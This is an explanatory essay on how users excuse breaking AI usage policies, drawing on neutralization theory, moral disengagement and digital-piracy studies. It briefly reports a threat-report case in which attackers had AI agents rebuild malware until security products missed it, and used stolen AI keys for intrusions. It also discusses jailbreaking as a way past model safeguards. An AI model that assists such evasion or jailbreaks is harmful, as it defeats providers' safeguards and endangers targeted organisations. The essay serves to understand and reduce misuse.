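# How users excuse breaking AI usage policies, and what reduces it

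## What do AI usage policies forbid, and who breaks them?

An AI usage policy is a provider's set of rules for what people may and may not do with its AI system. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models, OpenAI for ChatGPT and its other services, and Google for its generative AI products. These policies are part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the usage policy, and people agree to the terms by accessing the service, so the rules bind even users who have never read them.

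Many people who break AI usage policies still think of themselves as decent. Researchers have studied the same pattern for decades in other settings, including digital piracy and the misuse of computers at work. How far their findings apply to AI depends on what the policies cover, who breaks them, and what a study counts as a violation.

### What the policies cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The first sets universal standards for every user, including bans on weapons design, malware, fraud, election disinformation, sexual material involving minors and sexual images of real people made without their consent. The second sets conditions for high-risk uses such as medical advice, lending and hiring. A qualified person must review the model's recommendations before anyone relies on them, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. The third adds duties for particular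 products. For example, a chatbot that deals with the public must disclose that it is an AI.

People can easily break some of these rules without feeling that they are doing wrong. Anthropic bans erotic chats outright, and it bans submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". A manager also violates the policy by letting Claude rank job applicants and rejecting the bottom half without a qualified person reviewing the ranking, though the manager may well be trying to be fair.

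Other rules protect the safeguards themselves. Jailbreaking means getting an AI system to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic forbids users to bypass safeguards intentionally without its authorization, so someone who coaxes Claude into giving a forbidden answer has broken the policy even if they do nothing with it. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Its filters also cover fields where legitimate and harmful work look alike, such as computer security, and some professionals can apply for adjusted access.

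The other two companies' rules overlap heavily with these. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans tracking people without their consent, spam, malware, and automated decisions made without human supervision that seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment or housing. It also bans manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which the company has since replaced, prohibited harassment, the promotion of self-harm, non-consensual intimate content, weapons development and illicit goods, among other things.

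AI companies also change their rules. OpenAI says in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) that the revision effective 20 November clarified the protections for children and teenagers and the restrictions on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for those models. Anthropic revises its policy every year. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November, Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications. For instance, it gathered scattered rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section, and added controls for cases where Claude operates physical equipment.

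The addition that drew most of the press attention bars users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic means this for extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing are still allowed. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) pointed out that the company has set no precise threshold. Anthropic has also not established that Claude can suffer.

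Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, an ability it first gave certain models in August 2025, but the user can then open a new one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) noted. Whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts is less clear. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observed that the policy does not explicitly mention bans for this conduct. However, the general enforcement clause lets Anthropic warn, limit, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of any violation, with no exception for cruelty to models.

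This rule is unusually revealing for the study of excuses because the party it protects may have no interests to harm, and users must judge their own motives to apply words like "needless." A person who insults Claude for an hour can say, perhaps sincerely, that they were testing it.

### Provider, institution, state

Besides a usage policy, people who use AI are subject to the law and may also be subject to a school's or employer's rules. The same act can break one, two or all three, as these typical cases show.

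| Act | Anthropic's policy | School's or employer's rule | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking Claude at home to get erotic fiction about adults | Breaks it | None applies | Usually lawful |
| Polishing a routine email with Claude when the employer has not approved it | Complies | Breaks it | Usually lawful |
| Handing in an essay by Claude when the teacher has forbidden AI | Breaks it | Breaks it | Usually lawful |
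| Making a fake sexual image of a classmate | Breaks it | Usually breaks it | A crime in many countries |

The three sets of rules are connected. Anthropic's policy bans any use that violates applicable law, so every illegal use of Claude also violates the policy, though many policy violations are legal. The policy's rule on AI-assisted work similarly depends partly on the institution's rules, including what a teacher permits, so the same student essay can violate the policy in one class and be allowed in another.

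Which rule a study examines matters because the penalties differ so much. A court can fine or imprison someone, a university can fail or expel a student, and an employer can fire a worker. A provider acting alone can mostly only withhold its service, although Anthropic does report child sexual abuse material to the authorities. Research on whether the threat of a lawsuit reduces illegal downloading therefore involves a much heavier penalty than most people face for jailbreaking a chatbot. People may also respect some of these rules less than others. Someone who would never knowingly commit a crime may not take a company's terms of service seriously.

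### Who breaks the rules

People break AI usage policies for very different reasons, and it helps to sort them by what they want.

Hobbyists bypass safeguards for the challenge and may have no use for the forbidden output. Ordinary users who want blocked content, such as an erotic story, a celebrity's face or a medical answer, would skip the jailbreak if the system complied. Students and employees under pressure want to meet a deadline or a target. Many of them never have to bypass a safeguard, since a model will readily write an essay or summarize a contract, and the rule they break is often their school's or employer's rather than the provider's. Professional offenders use AI to steal, spy, defraud or spread propaganda, and breaking the provider's policy is incidental to that larger wrong.

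The categories overlap and affect each other. A bored employee may also be a hobbyist after work, and a hobbyist who posts a working jailbreak online supplies it to everyone else. Technical skill no longer separates the categories either. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind a cyber operation, because AI now supplies labour and tools that once required a well-funded team.

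That report, among the best public sources on professional offenders, describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. One actor targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The report also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

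In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers stole keys to AI services, and one attacker used a stolen key to run further intrusions for about three weeks. An offender who works through a victim's account loses little when the provider shuts that account down. A reminder about responsible use also seems unlikely to deter a state intelligence service. A measure may therefore work on students but not on offenders like these.

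The published cases cannot show how common such offenders are. Anthropic cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. They therefore leave out offenders who were careful enough to avoid detection, as well as those whose activity was unremarkable. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaches of its terms, regional restrictions and usage policy, but no one can tell from that total how many belonged to hobbyists, students or spies.

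### Punishment and other costs

Much of the research on stopping violations starts from deterrence, which means preventing an act through the punishment a person expects for it. The idea goes back to eighteenth-century writers on criminal law such as Cesare Beccaria. Its three components are certainty (how likely the person thinks punishment is), severity (how bad it would be), and speed (how soon after the act it would come).

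In the theory's simplest form, an act looks worthwhile to a person when *B* is greater than *p* × *S*, where *B* is what they expect to gain, *p* is the chance of punishment as they see it, and *S* is what they would lose if punished. Suppose a user values a forbidden output at $20 and their account at $500. If they think the chance of losing the account is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $5 and they go ahead. If they think it is 1 in 10, the expected cost is $50 and they stop. Delayed punishment deters less, because people tend to give less weight to a loss that is months away.

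All of these quantities are users' beliefs. Banning millions of accounts doesn't deter people who haven't heard about it, and a provider that bans hardly anyone may still deter many people who think it bans millions. A penalty can also be strong on one component and weak on another. When Claude ends an abusive conversation, the response is immediate but very mild, because the user can easily start a new chat. Dismissal for pasting client records into a chatbot would be severe, but an employee may think it so unlikely that they hardly consider it.

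Besides official penalties, people who break a rule can face informal sanctions, which are imposed by other people or by oneself, such as a friend's disapproval or one's own shame. Conversations with a chatbot usually take place in private, so classmates are less likely to find out about a violation and disapprove. The user may still feel guilty, but can avoid this through neutralization, a justification that lets a person break a rule they otherwise accept without feeling guilty.

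### Intentions, reports and logs

Studies of rule-breaking measure three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Stated intention is the easiest measure to collect. Researchers describe a situation, such as a student using a chatbot to write an essay due in the morning, and ask respondents how likely they would be to do the same. This lets researchers vary the threatened punishment while holding everything else fixed. But respondents have no deadline, gain nothing by cheating and can often guess which answer looks respectable. A warning might lower their stated likelihood of cheating only because it reminds them of that answer. If the same questionnaire also asks about excuses, respondents who tend to agree with any statement, or who want to appear consistent, will produce a correlation between excuses and intentions even if the excuses have no influence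 on what they do.

Self-reports are an improvement because they cover what people have actually done. But they depend on memory and candour, and students who fear discipline have reason to leave things out. Respondents also need to know the rule to report breaking it. The manager who let Claude rank the applicants, for example, would honestly answer "no" if asked about violating a usage policy.

Logged behaviour, such as prompts, downloads and account suspensions, doesn't depend on people's memory or honesty, but it does depend on what the system detects and how researchers count it. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for suspected misuse, including attempts to get round its protections. A log of this kind can include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Counting every blocked prompt as a violation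 would give too high a total, because legitimate requests get blocked too, while counting only banned accounts would miss everyone the provider failed to catch. A single company's log also can't distinguish users who stop after a warning from those who move to a rival service.

So a result on one measure may disappear or reverse on another. If a university announces that it will run software to detect AI-written essays, students might report lower intentions to cheat because the threat is fresh in their minds. In an end-of-year survey, they might admit to as much cheating as before. The number of flagged essays might still fall by half, because students had learned to reword the output before handing it in. All three measurements could be accurate, but the policy would look successful in a study that measured only intentions or only flagged essays.

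Logged violations can also fall while intentions stay the same. An extra identity check, for example, may cut violations sharply because people who still want the content find it too much bother to get. That may be good enough for a provider trying to prevent harm, but it would be poor evidence that anyone had come to accept the rule.

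## How do people excuse acts they think are wrong?

Much of the research on excuses for rule-breaking goes back to *Techniques of Neutralization* (Sykes and Matza, 1957), an article about why juvenile delinquents break laws they believe in. Sykes and Matza thought most delinquents didn't fit a leading theory of the time, which held that delinquents had reversed the values of respectable society and so saw their crimes as right.

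Sykes and Matza gave several reasons to think that delinquents believe their acts are wrong. Many felt guilt or shame when caught, rather than the indignation expected of someone who thought the act was right. They often admired honest people. They also limited whom they would rob or attack, with maxims such as not stealing from friends, and someone who saw nothing wrong in stealing would have little need of such limits. Most had grown up among adults who condemned delinquency, even when their parents broke the law themselves. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence of guilt feelings came from clinical work or from the impressions of people who dealt with young offenders.

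According to Sykes and Matza, delinquents can break a rule they accept because rules have exceptions. The ban on killing does not cover enemy soldiers in battle, and criminal law excuses people who acted in self-defence or while insane. Delinquents add exceptions that no court would accept, but otherwise go on believing in the rule. In the same way, a student who disapproves of cheating can let a chatbot write one essay in a bad week and still disapprove of cheating afterwards.

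### The five techniques

Sykes and Matza described five kinds of justification, which they called techniques of neutralization. The chatbot users quoted below are invented.

*Denial of responsibility* means blaming the act on something outside one's control. Besides calling their acts accidents, delinquents blamed unloving parents, bad companions or the neighbourhood they grew up in. In an invented example, a student says, "The chatbot offered to write the whole essay, and I just went along with it."

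In *denial of injury*, a person admits the act but insists it hurt nobody. Delinquents called vandalism "mischief" and car theft "borrowing". A user who jailbroke a chatbot to get erotica might say, "It's a dirty story on my own laptop. Who did I hurt?"

In *denial of the victim*, the offender admits the harm but claims that the injured party deserved it, as when a pupil vandalizes the school to get back at an unfair teacher. An AI user might say, "They trained this thing on everyone's writing without asking, so they can't complain when I trick it." Sykes and Matza also described a weaker form, in which the offender hardly thinks about a victim who is absent, unknown or a vague abstraction. Many people seem to regard large software companies this way.

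In *condemnation of the condemners*, a person shifts attention from the act to the people who disapprove of it by accusing them of hypocrisy or spite. An invented example is "These companies preach about safety and then sell to anyone who pages." When someone breaks an AI provider's rules, the injured party and the condemner are often the same company, so one complaint about the company can discredit it in both roles.

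In an *appeal to higher loyalties*, a person puts the demands of a small group, such as friends or a gang, above those of society. They still accept both sets of demands but feel they had to choose between them. For example, an employee might say, "My team was counting on that report, so I pasted the client's file into the chatbot."

### Later additions and an attempt at order

Sykes and Matza presented their list as a starting point, and other researchers have added to it since. Five additions matter most for AI use.

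- The *defence of necessity*, which W. William Minor described in 1981, holds that the person had no acceptable alternative.
- In the *metaphor of the ledger*, from Carl Klockars in 1974, a record of good behaviour pays for a lapse.
- *Entitlement* also treats the violation as a settling of accounts, but here the world owes the person something. For example, an employee who has worked unpaid overtime may feel free to take office supplies.
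- *"Everybody does it"* presents the violation as normal.
- *Postponement* puts off the reckoning. The person promises to behave better in future, or simply puts the guilt out of mind for now.

People can only use an excuse that fits their circumstances. Dickinson and Jacques (2019), in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales*, analysed interviews with 63 people who sold illegal drugs in and around St. Louis and Atlanta. Only the older, poorer sellers said they sold out of necessity. The younger ones had middle-class parents who met their material needs, so neither they nor anyone else would have believed that claim. By the same logic, a student with a free weekend will find it harder to claim necessity than one with three essays due on Monday.

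As the list of techniques grew, many of them overlapped, and researchers who picked different ones for their questionnaires got results that were hard to compare. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, therefore collected 1,251 different examples from the academic and professional literature and looked for a logical way to organize them all. They reasoned that a person can escape blame by denying that the act was wrong or by denying responsibility for it. Each denial can take two forms, which makes four groups, and they divided these into 12 techniques and 60 subtechniques. They also suggested a response to each group.

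| Group | What the person claims | Invented employee who pasted client records into a chatbot | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorting the facts | That isn't what happened | "The chatbot doesn't keep anything I type." | Confront them with the facts |
| Negating the norm | The rule doesn't decide this case | "Helping the client matters more than an IT rule." | Convince them that the rule matters |
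| Blaming the circumstances | Something outside me caused it | "With that deadline I had no other way." | Counter the supposed influence of the circumstances |
| Hiding behind oneself | Something inside me caused it | "I'm hopeless at keeping these rules straight." | Get them to take responsibility |

Most of the later additions belong to the second group. People who use these excuses admit the facts but argue that the rule should count against them only a little, or not at all. They may say that their past good deeds outweigh the act (the "ledger"), that they are entitled to it, that everybody does it, or that they will behave well in future. Appeals to necessity belong to the third group.

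The order of the groups also matters. An employee who can't persuade anyone that the chatbot stores nothing can still argue that the client came first, then blame the deadline, and finally plead incompetence. Using these excuses in the reverse order is harder, because an employee who blames the deadline admits having done something wrong. Kaptein and van Helvoort don't claim that people work through the groups in sequence. But if people can fall back from one excuse to the next, a campaign that refutes only one excuse may achieve very little.

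Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to classify 30 examples, to check whether other people would sort excuses the same way. The panel chose the intended subtechnique in 85% of cases and the intended technique in 93%. That is good agreement for such a fine-grained scheme, but it only shows that people can recognize the categories. The article did not test whether the suggested responses reduce violations.

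### Moral disengagement

*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) presents a closely related theory from psychology. In this theory, people adopt moral standards as they grow up and avoid violating them because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. But this self-control works only when something activates it, and people can switch it off at four points.

People can change how they see the act by giving it a moral purpose or a harmless name, or by comparing it with something worse. They can play down their own part by shifting responsibility to an authority or spreading it across a group. They can ignore or minimize the consequences. Or they can change how they see the victim by blaming them or regarding them as less than human.

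Bandura had experimental evidence for some of these mechanisms. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, people gave what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks when an experimenter ordered them to and accepted responsibility for the outcome. They obeyed more when the authority was more legitimate and closer to them. Edward Diener and colleagues found that people behaved more cruelly when the aggression had a harmless-sounding name. Bandura considered the ways of reinterpreting the act to be the most powerful mechanisms, because people who find a moral purpose in what they do can feel proud instead of guilty.

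Bandura also pointed out that people can feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the effects of what they do. An employee who feeds confidential records into a chatbot to meet a manager's target may be diligent in this way.

In *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) compared moral disengagement with neutralization item by item and judged that the two theories broadly match. Displaced and diffused responsibility in moral disengagement correspond to denial of responsibility in neutralization, minimized consequences to denial of injury, and blaming or dehumanizing the victim to denial of the victim.

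Bandura's main additions to Sykes and Matza's five techniques are a new one, comparison with something worse, and a broader idea of moral justification. Bandura's version covers any worthy cause, while Sykes and Matza wrote mainly about loyalty to a small group. Bandura also treats euphemism as a mechanism in its own right, whereas Sykes and Matza only gave examples of it. For instance, a student might say they "polished" an essay with a chatbot when they let it write every paragraph. But Bandura's list has no equivalent to condemning the condemners, which is a serious gap for anyone studying users who resent AI companies.

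The theories also overlap when researchers measure them with questionnaires. Ribeaud and Eisner gave preadolescents four scales drawn from neutralization, moral disengagement and a third, similar theory, and found that the answers correlated strongly enough to treat the scales as measures of one thing. Earlier studies of moral disengagement had found that young people who endorsed one mechanism tended to endorse the others. These scales mostly concerned aggression and bullying, so the result may not hold for adults breaking terms of service. If it does, a survey that lists a dozen excuses may mostly measure a general readiness to excuse oneself.

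### Does the excuse come before the act?

In both theories, people justify an act to themselves before they commit it. Sykes and Matza argued that justifications also come before the act, and make it possible by deflecting the person's own disapproval. Writers before them had mostly treated justifications as something offenders produce afterwards to ward off blame.

Critics have attacked the theory's claim that the excuse comes before the act more than any other part of it. If a survey finds that people who agree with "everybody does it" jailbreak chatbots more often, the excuse may have freed them to do it. But they may also have done it first, felt uneasy and then adopted the excuse, which would explain how they live with the violation but not why they committed it.

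The criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes reviewed five decades of research on neutralization theory in 2005 and found only mixed support for it. They thought this was partly because researchers had mistakenly treated neutralization as an explanation of why people start offending. The two reviewers doubted that this made sense, since a person can hardly neutralize something they have not yet done. They thought neutralization helps explain why people continue offending or stop.

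The conceptual part of this objection is not very strong. People can dread guilt before they act, just as they can dread a fine, and a justification could relieve that dread. The evidence is a bigger problem for Sykes and Matza. Dickinson and Jacques report limited support for the idea that excuses precede a first offence, with Robert Agnew's 1994 work on violence as an exception. Several researchers, including Minor and Travis Hirschi, have therefore placed excuses after the first offence and before later ones. On this account, someone might jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity, decide afterwards that it was harmless, and have that excuse ready the next time.

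Maruna and Copes also rejected the assumption that excuses are always bad and that reform means accepting complete responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with Kaptein and van Helvoort's advice to make people take responsibility. A worker who says "I was under terrible pressure that month" may be preparing to break the rule again, or may be explaining a lapse so that they can go back to seeing themselves as someone who follows the rule.

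Studies that follow the same people over time should help to settle whether the excuse or the act comes first, but two such studies reached different conclusions. Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues (2014), in *Rationalizing Delinquency*, used data on 626 young people in New Hampshire. They found that attitudes and delinquent behaviour influenced each other, but that behaviour had a much stronger effect. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, used data from an American gang-prevention programme. They reported that accepting neutralizations had a causal effect on delinquency, as Sykes and Matza would have expected.

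Neither study is decisive. Both inferred causation from statistical models of survey data, without changing young people's excuses to see what would happen. Rebellon and colleagues measured attitudes toward delinquency, which can include real approval as well as excuses. Topalli and colleagues found that young people fell into four groups whose levels of neutralizing stayed stable from age 12 to 16, which looks more like a lasting trait than an excuse made when an opportunity arises. That trait could accompany others, like impulsiveness, that lead to delinquency by themselves.

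*Neutralization* (2021), a review chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, concludes that neutralizations play an important role in the decision to offend, but lists whether they come before the act among the theory's unresolved problems. Kaptein and van Helvoort dropped the distinction between excuses made before and after the act because other researchers increasingly use the terms for the two interchangeably. That is reasonable for sorting excuses into types, but when the aim is to prevent violations, timing matters most.

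### Excuse or sincere disagreement?

Neutralization theory applies only to people who accept the rule they break, because someone who thinks the rule is wrong has no guilt to neutralize. Sykes and Matza gave conscientious objectors and early Christian sects as examples of such dissenters. They also drew on the sociologist Max Weber's observation that a thief can recognize a law as legitimate without accepting that it is morally right. Similarly, an AI user can accept that a company may set rules for its own product but think a particular rule is silly.

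This makes it hard to interpret what people say. A user who has jailbroken a chatbot to write erotica might say, "It's fiction about adults, and it hurts nobody." That is an excuse if the user thinks the ban is sensible and feels uneasy about breaking it, but a sincere objection if the user considers the ban prudish and would gladly tell the company so. The statement may also be true, but that doesn't settle whether it is an excuse or an objection. Sykes and Matza deliberately set aside whether a justification was valid and asked only whether it deflected blame.

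People sometimes give excuses even for acts they do not think are wrong. Dickinson and Jacques interviewed drug sellers and found that those who sold marijuana, LSD or mushrooms rarely felt guilty about selling. One said, "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong," and several compared the ban on marijuana to Prohibition. They still gave many excuses when the interviewers asked about guilt, although by Sykes and Matza's logic they needed none. They said, for example, that they forced nobody to buy and that their customers benefited.

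Dickinson and Jacques think that these justifications protected the sellers' self-image. When they told their life stories, most did not describe themselves as "drug dealers", a term they kept for people who carried guns or sold heroin. In the researchers' view, a direct question about guilt treated them as dealers, so they defended themselves. If so, a questionnaire on excuses may prompt some of the excuses it records. Some sellers did feel bad about other things, such as disappointing their parents or taking a stupid risk with their future. The researchers found the sellers through their own contacts, so the sample cannot represent drug sellers in general, but it does show that people may justify an act they don't regret.

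Researchers can look for signs of whether a person is excusing a violation or disagrees with the rule. One is whether the person thinks the rule should exist at all, and it is best to ask this before mentioning any violation. Another is whether they would let other people break it for the same reason. A third, from Sykes and Matza, is how they react when caught, since guilt suggests an excuse and indignation suggests disagreement. But indignation can mislead, because Sykes and Matza noticed that indignant delinquents often seemed angry only at the bad luck or lack of skill that got them caught.

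Someone who keeps excusing their behaviour by saying a rule is pointless may also come to believe it. This would fit the finding by Rebellon and colleagues that behaviour shapes attitudes. A user who now sincerely objects to the ban on erotica could have started out by making excuses.

### What each reading predicts

These disputes have practical consequences, which are easiest to see by adding guilt to the simple model of deterrence, in which people weigh the expected gain *B* against the expected penalty *p* × *S*. Let *G* be the guilt a person would expect to feel without an excuse, and *e* the share of it that an excuse removes. The person then goes ahead when

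*B* > *p* × *S* + (1 − *e*) × *G*.

Suppose a user values a forbidden output at $20, expects a penalty worth $5, and would pay $30 to avoid the guilt. Without an excuse, the total cost is $35, so they refrain. An excuse that removes two thirds of the guilt lowers the cost to $15, so they go ahead. If the provider then persuades them that the excuse is weak, and it removes only one third of the guilt, the cost rises to $25 and they refrain. So if people make excuses before they break a rule, weakening those excuses should reduce violations, especially among people who accept the rule and are close to undecided about breaking it.

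If people only make excuses after the act, *e* is zero when they decide whether to do it. Weakening the excuse will then make them feel worse afterwards without changing the number of violations. The campaign might still look successful in a survey, because more people would reject the excuse.

If people form an excuse after their first violation and use it before the next, weakening excuses would reduce repeat violations but not first ones. A provider would have to count first-time and repeat violators separately to detect this.

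If someone sincerely rejects the rule, *G* is zero, and the quality of their excuses makes no difference. A provider can still deter them with a more certain or severe penalty. It can also try to convince them that the rule is right, which would raise *G*, or it can change the rule.

A correlation between excuses and violations fits all of these possibilities, which limits what researchers can learn from surveys alone, including the many surveys of digital pirates. A better test is to weaken an excuse for some people, leave it alone for others, and then count the violations in each group. If violations stayed the same, the excuse might never have mattered, or people might have replaced it with another one.

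## What has digital piracy shown about these excuses?

Digital piracy means copying or sharing music, films, software or games without the copyright holder's permission. It suits neutralization theory well, because many pirates are otherwise law-abiding. Researchers have surveyed pirates about their excuses since at least 2000, and there is much more research on them than on AI users. Most participants were students, many of them American, and most studies measured excuses and piracy in a single questionnaire.

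### Surveys of students

An early test gave the theory little support. *Neutralization theory and online software piracy* (Hinduja, 2007) found only a weak link between nine excuses and whether American university students had pirated software. The answers are also old, as the sample of 507 appears to be the one that *Deindividuation and internet software piracy* (Hinduja, 2008) dates to the summer of 2000.

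In *Neutralizing music piracy*, Ingram and Hinduja (2008) analyzed 2003 survey responses from 2,032 undergraduates at a large Midwestern university. Denial of responsibility, denial of injury, denial of the victim and the appeal to higher loyalties predicted moderate levels of music piracy, as opposed to none, but the links were again weak.

One reason may be that the theory applied to few of these students. All but 206 of the 2,032 approved of downloading music this way, so most had little guilt to neutralize. If Sykes and Matza were right, excuses should matter most among the students who disapproved. Ingram and Hinduja found some evidence of this. The appeal to higher loyalties had more influence on disapproving students, and those who disapproved but pirated a little were more likely to condemn the condemners than those who never pirated. But the numbers are small, with only 14 of the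 disapproving students pirating heavily.

A weak link between excuses and piracy could also disappear once researchers allow for other causes, such as having friends who pirate. Morris and Higgins (2009), in *Neutralizing Potential and Self-Reported Digital Piracy*, checked this with 585 students at two American universities in autumn 2006. They tested excuses alongside low self-control, peer influence, and "microanomie" (putting one's own advancement above other values). Excuses still predicted how much music, video and software students said they had pirated, though less clearly for software. They also predicted students' willingness to illegally download a music CD, but not a video.

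Morris and Higgins called this "modest support" for neutralization theory. What a student's friends did seemed to be the strongest factor, and the researchers suggested that friends may also help a student develop excuses. If so, friends and excuses can be part of the same explanation, because a friend who passes on a file may also pass on a reason why taking it is fine.

### Excuses made for piracy

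Smallridge and Roberts (2013), in *Crime Specific Neutralizations*, thought that some excuses might be specific to piracy and added two to the usual list. One is defiance of digital rights management (DRM), the software that restricts how buyers can use a digital product. Some single-player games won't run without a constant internet connection, and pirates can claim to be protesting against such restrictions or getting round them. The other is the promise to buy later, where pirates claim they are only trying the product out.

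The researchers invited 4,000 students at two American universities to take part. Only 8.9% responded, and removing incomplete answers left 304. These students read a scenario for each of four kinds of piracy, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to do the same, and reported what they had pirated in the past month.

The excuse that best predicted willingness to pirate differed by product. For games it was defiance of DRM, with a standardized coefficient of 0.33. This means that students one standard deviation higher on defiance were about a third of a standard deviation more willing to pirate, when the other factors in the analysis were equal. For software it was necessity, at 0.46, perhaps because courses often require expensive programs. For music and films it was "everybody does it", at about 0.30. This fits Dickinson and Jacques's finding that drug sellers used only the excuses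 that their circumstances made believable.

Accepting the promise to buy later rarely predicted piracy or willingness to pirate, and when it did, the results conflicted. Students who accepted one version of the promise were less willing to pirate games but more likely to have pirated films, games or software in the past month. The promise may sometimes be sincere. Smallridge and Roberts cite a survey by Joe Karaganis and Lennart Renkema in which pirates bought about 30% more digital music than other people did.

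Some of the older excuses were even linked to less piracy. Students who denied responsibility were less willing to pirate music and films, and those who condemned the condemners were less likely to have pirated recently. Smallridge and Roberts suggest that some excuses don't suit piracy. The results could also be a statistical artifact, because students who accepted one excuse tended to accept the rest. When predictors overlap this much, a regression can give some of them a negative sign that means very little. When the researchers combined all the excuses into one scale, a higher score went with more piracy in every analysis. That supports the suspicion that such questionnaires mostly measure a general readiness to excuse oneself.

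Rankings of individual excuses therefore deserve little trust, though the appeal to higher loyalties recurs across studies. Siponen, Vance and Willison (2012), in *New insights into the problem of software piracy*, surveyed 183 people and singled out this excuse and condemnation of the condemners. Sikolia, Bahr and Biros (2025), in *Software Piracy*, found that the same two excuses, along with the metaphor of the ledger, predicted intentions to pirate among 338 American business students. The appeal to higher loyalties also predicted piracy for Ingram and Hinduja and in most of Smallridge and Roberts's analyses, while the results for condemnation of the condemners are less consistent.

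### What pirates say unprompted

When a questionnaire lists excuses, people may agree with some they had not thought of themselves. Brown (2016), in *Where do beliefs about Music Piracy come from*, avoided this by reading what people wrote unprompted. For 90 days he followed Twitter posts with the hashtags #piracy, #torrent and #piratebay. He also read public forums and the YouTube comments on a documentary about the founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

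Brown found all five of Sykes and Matza's techniques, most often the three kinds of denial. People complained that they had no legal way to watch a film, pointed out that musicians earn most of their money from concerts, or made fun of rich film companies for worrying about losses. He tentatively added a sixth technique, "denial of motives", in which pirates say that a true artist cares more about being heard than being paid.

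Other pirates rejected these excuses. One, who had used The Pirate Bay that day, told fellow commenters, "You people need to be honest and acknowledge that you're stealing" (Brown altered the wording slightly to protect the writer's identity). Neutralization theory does not obviously account for people like this, who neither excuse the act nor defend it. Arguing against the excuses would not stop them, since they already agree that the excuses are wrong. Their guilt may be too weak to outweigh the appeal of a free film, especially when they see almost no risk. One YouTube commenter thought a pirate was less likely to be caught than to be struck by lightning.

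People who post under #piratebay aren't typical pirates, and their posts don't reveal whether they had the excuse in mind before they downloaded. Interviews can go deeper. Robert Moore and Elizabeth McMullan interviewed 44 student pirates for a 2009 article, and Smallridge and Roberts report that every one gave some neutralization as the main reason for continuing after learning that piracy was illegal. But the interviews included no one who didn't pirate, and such people might accept the same excuses, so the interviews may not support the theory much more strongly than the surveys do, though they appear to. If nearly everyone thinks record companies are rich enough, that belief can't explain why only some people pirate.

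### Do the excuses cause the piracy?

Higgins, Wolfe and Marcum (2008), in *Music Piracy and Neutralization*, tried to get better evidence of cause and effect by surveying students every week for four weeks. The number of students fell from 292 in the first week to 185 in the last. Each week, the students reported how often they had downloaded music without paying in the past week and how much they agreed with six excuses.

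Students who made more excuses at the start also pirated more at the start, a fairly strong link with a standardized coefficient of 0.50. But this compares excuses and piracy at the same moment. It matters more whether the students whose excuses weakened fastest also cut their piracy fastest, and the coefficient for this was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. Higgins and colleagues wrote that piracy changed as the excuses changed, but this result doesn't support that claim.

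Students who made the most excuses at the start reduced their piracy more over the month, but they also tended to pirate more in the first place, so they had more room to cut back. Both excuses and piracy declined on average. The researchers thought the weekly questions might have made students reflect on what they were doing, but nobody can know without a comparison group that skipped the questions. Students may also have grown tired of reporting their downloads, or had less time for music that month.

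A later German survey found that excuses had no direct effect on piracy once the analysis accounted for attitudes to it. Claudia Wilhelm asked 292 media and communication students aged 18 to 29 about denial of injury, denial of the victim and their own use of pirated video. According to NewsLab's summary of her 2020 article, students who accepted these excuses had more favourable attitudes to piracy, and students with more favourable attitudes tended to pirate more.

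This result may mean that excuses gradually turn into a sincere belief that piracy is acceptable. It could also be partly an artefact of the questions. Wilhelm measured excuses with statements such as that illegal use is fair because big media companies earn enough, and attitudes with statements such as "Digital piracy is bad". Someone who agrees with the first is likely to reject the second, so the effects of excuses and attitudes are hard to separate statistically.

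The influence could also run the other way. Hashim, Kannan and Wegener (2018), in *Central Role of Moral Obligations in Determining Intentions*, propose that people's attitudes to piracy shape how much moral obligation they feel, because they want to rationalize what they do. On this view, a person who enjoys free films comes to feel less obliged to pay for them.

### How excuses compare with other predictors

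*Nature or Nurture?* (Lowry, Zhang and Wu, 2016) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 257 studies with 126,622 participants. Fifty-nine of the studies, with 33,462 participants, measured excuses. The table gives the average correlation of piracy with excuses and with some other predictors.

| Predictor | Average correlation with piracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-control | 0.477 | 0.292 to 0.627 |
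| Confidence in one's ability to pirate | 0.309 | 0.223 to 0.391 |
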